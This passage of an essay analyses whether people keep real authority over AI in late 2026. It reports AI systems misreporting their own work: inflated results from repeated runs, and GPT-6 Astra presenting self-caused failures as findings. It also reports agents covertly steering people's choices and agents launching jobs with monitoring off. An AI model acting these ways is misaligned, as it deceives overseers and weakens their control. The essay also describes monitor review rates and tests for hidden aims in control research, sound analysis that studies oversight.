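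On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method slowed training, and some of the gain came from outside the method, so Epoch corrected for both and put the figure at 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still did not match the human method. This suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as having one.

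Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models repeated almost identical training runs, and they wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the true value, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully.

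Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. In the October study, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

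The models did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that involved judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures, which its own mistake had caused, as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A second study followed on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the standard of a paid contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

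These studies support the limited prediction that people would still be needed in open-ended research in the autumn of 2026. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) adds support from two case studies, in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. All this evidence comes from a handful of projects. Unlike the reviewer experiments, the Epoch studies compare AI with a human standard and do not measure whether an AI system does better with a reviewer than without one.

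Epoch has also openly changed which tasks it tests. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers always dropped a task once a model had mastered it, the finding that no model met the standard on any task would be true no matter what the models could do. Publishing a list of dropped tasks beside the scores would prevent this.

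### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days after the second Epoch study, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

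The proof refutes the prediction that AI could not contribute to the deepest problems in mathematics. It also weakens the narrower prediction that a person must choose the approach, since by Alpöge's own account Claude outpaced him towards the end. It does not refute that prediction, because Alpöge guided the work at first.

A defender might now say that human judgment in mathematics lies in choosing which problems deserve attention. Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that mathematical invention consists largely of choosing well, so the defender need not be redefining judgment just to save the claim. The defender still has to make the view testable. For example, mathematicians could receive conjectures from people and from AI systems without knowing the source, and researchers could count how many from each source led to important work within five years.

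This result probably differs from Epoch's partly because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can try, fail and try again without a person judging each attempt. No such checker exists for research plans. The gap between the two results is evidence about what models learn easily, and it may close if developers find a way to train models on open-ended work.

### How to test a value claim

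Experiments cannot refute value claims, but this is no objection to them, because they are not predictions. The claim that slavery is wrong is not falsifiable either. Even Popper thought one can criticise an irrefutable theory by asking what problem it was meant to solve and whether it solves it better than its rivals.

One way to criticise a value claim is to apply it consistently. Suppose someone says that no AI system should convict a defendant, because nobody can explain how it reached its verdict. Juries in England and the United States generally give no reasons for their verdicts either, so she must oppose juries too, find a relevant difference between them and AI, or give up her reason. She may well find a difference, such as that jurors are the defendant's equals, but then her objection to AI rests on that difference rather than on the lack of an explanation.

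Another way to test the claim is to examine its consequences. Someone who says that people must always decide, even if they decide worse, should say whether this holds if human air traffic control would cause one extra death a year, or a thousand. If she would accept automated control to prevent a thousand deaths, she thinks the right to decide has limited weight, and she can argue about how much.

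Many value claims also depend on facts. The responsibility argument assumes that there is little point in blaming a machine. If machines came to understand their wrongs and care about them, that assumption would be false, and defenders of the argument would have to reconsider it even though their values had not changed.

These methods are weaker than experiments. Two people can hold opposite views that are each consistent, and someone determined to keep a view can accept every unpleasant consequence of it. Surviving criticism therefore doesn't prove a value claim, and critics can fairly object when a defender presents such a claim as confidently as a measured result.

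### Measuring an AI's value judgments

People who expect AI to make better value judgments than humans face the same charge. If they say that it will do so "eventually", no failure can refute them, because there is always more time. They also need a measure of better judgment. In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, Prewitt (2024) examines the obvious candidates:

- Ask users how well the system does. But users may be wrong, and the claim is that the system judges better than they do.
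- Score its answers against those of great philosophers. But somebody has to decide which philosophers were great.
- Count features that people associate with beauty or goodness. But this assumes that beauty or goodness consists of those features.
- Let an authority decide. But accepting an authority's verdict is also a decision about value.

Whoever chooses a measure has therefore already taken a position on the values it is supposed to test.

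Prewitt adds that a system's score can improve while the system stays the same. Suppose a system predicts people's moral verdicts correctly 70% of the time. If 40% of people then start adopting whatever it says, it will be right about all of them and still right about 70% of the rest, so its score will rise to 82% even though it has learned nothing about morality. Chess players can safely learn from programs because the rules of chess determine who wins, but no such rules determine whether a machine has improved people's moral views or corrupted them.

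He goes too far in concluding that researchers will never learn anything worth taking seriously from such measurements. They can measure parts of good judgment that most people already accept, such as whether a system treats like cases alike, gets the facts right and gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. They could also ask people to judge a set of dilemmas immediately and again after a month of reading and discussion, and see whether the system predicts the later verdicts. These people would have to form their views without the system's help to avoid the problem with the rising score. Treating considered opinions as better than first reactions is a value judgment, but researchers can state it openly and others can dispute it.

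If the difficulty of measurement prevents anyone from showing that a machine judges values better than people, it also prevents anyone from showing that people judge them better. Prewitt accepts that human value judgments are fallible, but he wants people to remember that they are the authorities on such questions "no matter what AI seems to be capable of". That is a claim about who should decide, and it needs a supporting argument, such as one based on the right to decide.

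### Three versions that evidence could refute

Defenders can answer the charge that their claim could never be proved wrong by saying in advance what would change their minds. Each version of the claim below includes a task, a date and a result that would refute it.

1. *Until the end of 2028, research plans by the best AI system will be better if an experienced researcher can overrule it.* The system would write several hundred plans, some alone and some with a researcher, and graders would score them without knowing which were which. Defenders would first state the smallest improvement that would justify the researcher's time, say two points out of 100. The claim would be false if the trial were precise enough to rule out an improvement that large.

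2. *Until the end of 2028, no test will find 98% of the AI systems that have hidden bad aims.* One team would train many systems, give some of them hidden aims and tell them how the test works. A second team would then try to identify those systems without wrongly accusing many of the others. Even a perfect score on a few systems would prove little. A test that catches only 98% would still catch 149 out of 149 about one time in 20, so the second team would need roughly that many successes without a miss to refute the claim with 95% confidence. It would also have to find bad aims that had arisen by accident, since these may be harder to detect than planted ones.

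3. *Until the end of 2028, people who have studied the reasons will accept a citizens' panel's decisions on conflicts of value more often than an AI system's.* The panel and the system would each decide the same 100 local disputes, such as how late a bar may play music beside a block of flats. An editor would rewrite both sets of reasons in one style. Other residents, who had not consulted an AI system about the disputes, would hear objections to each decision and say which they accepted. The claim would be false if they accepted the system's decisions at least as often as the panel's, by a margin too large for chance to explain or in repeated trials.

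## Whether human authority is more than an aspiration

Some critics share the wish that people stay in charge of AI, but think nobody has a plan for fulfilling it. Without a plan, they argue, even a well-defended value may have no effect on what people do. A plan would have to name the decisions that people will keep, and give companies a reason not to hand those decisions to AI when their rivals do. It would also need a way to detect when people are formally responsible for a decision but no longer make it themselves.

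### The dispute of November 2026

The executives who argued about human control in November 2026 mostly wanted the same thing. On 2 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Abu Dhabi that there "should not be a handoff to AI" and that this was not open to debate, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). He said the principle set OpenAI apart from other AI companies. In a post covered two days later by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he wrote that the requirement to keep people in control "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

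Altman was less definite about how to do this. In an interview on 18 November, he said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both thought giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" but disagreed about the risks and the steps needed to prevent it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, joined the debate after Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In an essay on X, he wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He urged the whole industry to leave its "default path" but, as The Free Press Journal points out, did not say whether Meta was on it.

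On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also described an Anthropic slide from several years ago that included the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide was disclosed in a lawsuit. Anthropic responded that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

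Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd, and compared government by AI to autocracy. He then accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) suggests that the executives may differ less in practice than in rhetoric.

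Amodei's complaint was largely fair, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without people. But it also applies to him, because he says "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI and does not identify a process either.

In December, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the dispute in his newsletter, thezvi, and concluded that "The Plan is No Plan". In his view, most AI companies know that people do not want a handover and that it is not a good solution, but have nothing better to offer. He accepts that Amodei has consistently opposed a handover in public. He also discusses two researchers who reject the idea, Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI. Barak would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, to keep people in control and trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would work only with a cap on the rate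 of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

Mowshowitz says he has not seen a workable plan, which does not prove that none is possible. But a workable plan would have to overcome an economic pressure that exists even if every executive sincerely wants people to stay in charge.

### Why competition pushes people out of decisions

In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not necessarily his employer's, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its factories. They do all this better than competitors whose staff work alongside AI, so human involvement only slows the company down, and its owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

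In Ball's example, people can lose control even though nobody wants that and no machine seizes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to governments and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human work, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. Losing influence in one area can then cause losses in others. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI could spend that money lobbying against laws that require human approval.

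Oil states suggest how this might happen. A government that lives on oil revenue can often ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. But Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, probably because its courts, parties and elections were already strong. Dependence on human labour is therefore one source of people's influence, and good institutions can partly replace it. Nobody knows whether they still could if human labour lost nearly all its economic value.

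### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering shows why companies may gain most from removing the last people. In 1967, Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a task that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. Suppose people do a share *h* of the work, measured by the time it takes, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The whole task then becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

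times faster. However large *s* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/*h*. If people hold 20% of the work and the rest becomes instant, the speed-up stops at 5 times. At 5%, it stops at 20 times.

| Share of the work people hold | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

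The disadvantage of keeping people in the process also grows as AI gets faster, even if people take no longer than before. When AI works 10 times faster than people, a company that leaves 1% of the work to them is about 8% slower than a fully automated rival. When AI works 100 times faster, the same company is only half as fast as its rival.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) applies Amdahl's law to the companies that build AI, citing Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, such a session would finish in a fifth of the time. The company would not necessarily get five times as much done, because an engineer may keep one session waiting while she answers another.

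The law assumes that each step must wait for the one before. People can often check one piece of work while agents continue with the next, which removes much of the delay. People may also not be the slowest part. Suppose experiments on scarce chips take 30% of a project's time and cannot be sped up, human decisions take 5%, and AI does the rest instantly. The project is then 2.9 times as fast as before, and removing the people would raise this only to 3.3. Human decisions slow a project only slightly while hardware is the main constraint, but they matter more to its speed as the supply of chips grows.

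### How much AI companies have already delegated

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models. Their November 2026 report collects what AI companies have published about handing their own research to AI agents and divides that research into execution, review and decision-making.

| Function | What the companies' figures indicate | What the figure leaves open |
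|---|---|---|
| Execution | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopted | How closely people directed it |
| Execution | OpenAI's research agents did 5.7 workdays of work for each human workday | How much faster research became |
| Review | People at Anthropic read about 50 agent transcripts a week, out of an estimated 50 to 100 million | What happens outside the company's most-used internal platform |
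| Review | OpenAI's monitors passed 0.001% to 0.01% of coding transcripts to people | Whether the share has changed since March |
| Decision-making | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | Which decisions people still make within that work |

Agents do most of the execution. Anthropic estimates that AI does at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of its AI research, though often under close human direction. At OpenAI, the ratio of agent work to human work rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 in November, but many agents may try things a person would have known not to try.

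The figures on review are easy to misread. Apollo calculated the shares from numbers that the companies chose to publish. For Anthropic, it worked out the total number of transcripts from the roughly 100,000 a week that automated monitors flag, which is one to two in every thousand. The shares count only dedicated safety reviews, so they leave out an engineer who reads the code her own agent has just written. A small share is not necessarily bad, since 50 well-chosen transcripts may reveal more than 50,000 random ones. A greater worry is that, according to Apollo, no company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

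Companies have delegated decision-making to AI less than any other function. People still set the main research directions and decide whether to train or release a model. Apollo goes beyond the evidence in its summary when it takes the 26% figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. It also says Claude does not work fully autonomously on any kind of AI research the company measured. However, in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the overall direction.

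OpenAI similarly says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

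People can also formally keep a decision while an agent largely determines the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), in which researchers covertly assigned each agent an option to favour. The people the agents were helping chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often people would have chosen it without the agents' influence, so the figure does not show how many people the agents persuaded. If half would have chosen it anyway, the agents changed the result in about 36% of cases, which would still be a large effect.

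### Evidence that people still set the pace

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people still contribute a great deal. In October 2026, the company reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, and that its AI progress had not significantly accelerated, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The 88% is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 90%, because AI can write nearly all the code in a change that a person steered. It doesn't measure how much people contributed to each change, and a one-line instruction might count.

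DeepMind's position may already be changing. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His interview was published on 29 November. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. In any case, DeepMind's 88% is evidence about what AI cannot yet do alone, and it does not show that people would keep their role once AI could do the work without them.

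Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more lasting reason to expect people to matter. They think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, may take years to adopt a system that already works, because it has to change its contracts, training and insurance. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and do not assume that superintelligence will remake everything at once.

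Their view exposes a weakness in Ball's example. A company gains by removing people only if the law and its customers let it. If every bank must have a person answer for a refused loan, no bank loses business to a rival by employing that person. But institutions constrain an AI company's internal research much less than they constrain a hospital or a bank. Institutions can also change under pressure from companies that would profit, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

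### Reserving decisions for people

The simplest remedy is a list of decisions that nobody may delegate to AI. Pistillo and colleagues suggest the list could include approving an expensive training run, releasing a model, pausing development and weakening the oversight of agents. As of November, Anthropic was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but had not said which.

A simplified version of a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) shows an economic advantage of a short list. Suppose the right choice is worth *B* to a director, and her agent recommends that choice with probability α. If she investigates, she always chooses correctly, so investigating is worth (1 − α)*B* to her on average. If *B* is £100,000 and the agent is right 70% of the time, investigating is worth £30,000. If the agent is right 99% of the time, it is worth only £1,000, and a busy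 director will sign without looking. A good agent can therefore acquire effective authority without disobeying anyone. But if *B* is £100 million, investigating the same agent's recommendation is worth £1 million, so it pays her to investigate.

The model suggests that people should concentrate on a few decisions with very high stakes, where their time is worth spending. It also shows that relying on an agent's record is dangerous, because the director cannot observe α directly. If the agent's aims change after she stops investigating, she may not find out until it has done harm.

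A list of decisions reserved for people is also easy to get around. An agent that may not approve a large training run might approve twenty small ones that together achieve the same thing. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents at OpenAI have already launched jobs with monitoring switched off, and their list would reserve decisions to weaken oversight for people. A company therefore has to make its computer systems require a person's credentials for the reserved actions, as well as writing the list into a policy.

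### Disclosure

Apollo's main proposal is that a US government centre for AI standards should decide what companies must report about delegation. Companies would report their lists of decisions reserved for humans, how much computing power agents may use at their own discretion, how long people take to deal with problems, and every time an agent made a reserved decision. Independent assessors would check the reports.

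Companies would also plant errors in their agents' work and report how many got past both the automated monitors and the people. American airport security officials already run a similar test, projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice. Such tests probably overstate how well screeners perform, since people look harder when they suspect a test.

Disclosure would answer the critics' complaint that nobody would notice a handover, and it would slow the companies down very little. But it would not restore control that people had already lost, so a government would have to decide in advance what to do if, say, reviewers began to miss half the planted errors. Voluntary reports are not enough. In the most extensive outside assessment so far, a company redacted most of the decisive evidence, and the assessors dropped a planned check of how much computing power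 went to safety.

### Limits on the rate of progress

Amodei and OpenAI each made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting period deliberately adds a step that AI can't shorten, which under Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. If a new model takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 8%. But even if AI could build a model instantly, the wait would allow no more than 26 generations a year.

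Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six generations a year. Business Standard attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. The rule also doesn't limit how much a model can improve in one generation, which might be a great deal, and the company could avoid the rule by calling a new model a minor update. Above all, Anthropic can change the rule whenever it likes, and the rule binds no other company.

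In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* credits the piece to Altman, Brockman and the company.) OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

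OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it depends on the text and on how each model splits words into pieces, so companies would have to agree on a common test. Later training can also make a model much better at solving problems without lowering its perplexity. The essay gives no figure for any threshold and leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Earlier in the month, Altman had said that AI was already "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists.

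Any limit on AI has to hold up under competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that many people in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international way of pacing development.

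In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose two AI companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. Each company then earns 1 more by racing, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make caution the better choice for both. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be more than 2, so a cap on progress depends on inspection as well as on the size of the fine.

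The companies' behaviour suggests that the dilemma is less severe than this. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed its next model without knowing whether others would do the same. Some executives may prefer caution as long as their rivals are cautious too. If so, reliable information about rivals' actions could help almost as much as a penalty. But pauses of a few weeks do not show that a company would give up its lead.

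The Trump administration has objected that the United States cannot pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a serious objection to an American pause, but not to a limit that both countries observe and can check. The two governments have begun to discuss AI but have not published such a limit. Ball prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation. According to The Harvard Salient, he fears that a ban would drive dangerous development underground, as drug laws did with drugs.

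### Not building superintelligence

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all. OpenAI accepts a conditional version of this and says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. That condition means little until somebody specifies what evidence would show that a project was surrendering control and who could then stop it.

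In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, instead called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The verification argument supports using such a delay to develop reliable ways of checking what AI systems are aiming at, since without them the delay would only postpone the problem.

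Unlike the other remedies, refraining from building superintelligence would spare people from having to control something far more capable than themselves. But it would need at least as much inspection as a cap, for as long as anyone could build superintelligence. People would also lose whatever cures and discoveries superintelligence might have produced. Refraining also would not stop the process Ball describes, because the company in his account needs only AI that is better than people at running a business, which may fall well short of superintelligence. A ban would therefore have to be combined with rules about which decisions ordinary AI systems may make.

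### How to tell effective authority from nominal authority

*machine organizations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways an AI model could come to control the company that built it. The model might seize control against people's wishes, or the board might openly appoint it chief executive. In the third case, which is harder to detect, the human chief executive keeps his title and attends important meetings, but the model writes his messages and plans the company's strategy. Employees approve its work without seriously checking it, because by then they are more likely to add mistakes than to remove them.

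An outsider who saw only the organisation chart would think that people were still in charge. The following tests look for effective authority instead.

| What people need | How to test for it | Sign that their authority is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Plant flawed proposals among sound ones | They approve both at the same rate |
| Their own options | Ask them to propose options before they see the agent's | They can only choose from the agent's list |
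| Time | Measure how long they take to stop an action, from the first warning | The harm is irreversible before they can act |
| Power to refuse | Stop a real project, and see what happens to the person who stopped it | The work continues, or the person loses her job |
| A workable alternative | Run the institution without the system for a week | Nobody can do the work |

Someone who fails these tests but must sign for the results is a moral crumple zone.

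Apollo proposes measuring human judgment by the share of flawed proposals that people override, but that share can mislead on its own. A reviewer who rejected 80% of all proposals at random would score about as well as one who rejected 80% of the flawed proposals and only 5% of the sound ones. Testers therefore have to count both the flawed proposals that people approve and the sound ones they reject. The most important decisions will also be hard to test. A board that approves three new models a year would soon notice ten planted proposals, so testers may have to use realistic exercises instead.

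It is easier to test whether people can act in time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A large incident could involve much longer delays. If it produced 5,000 warnings and reviewers kept reading 50 transcripts a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

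The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in the autumn of 2026 are evidence that their executives have effective authority over the largest decisions. A refusal that costs a company money is stronger evidence than a promise to refuse. But stopping a whole training programme does not show that anyone understands the thousands of smaller choices that agents make during it, or that people outside the companies could have stopped it if the executives had wanted to continue.
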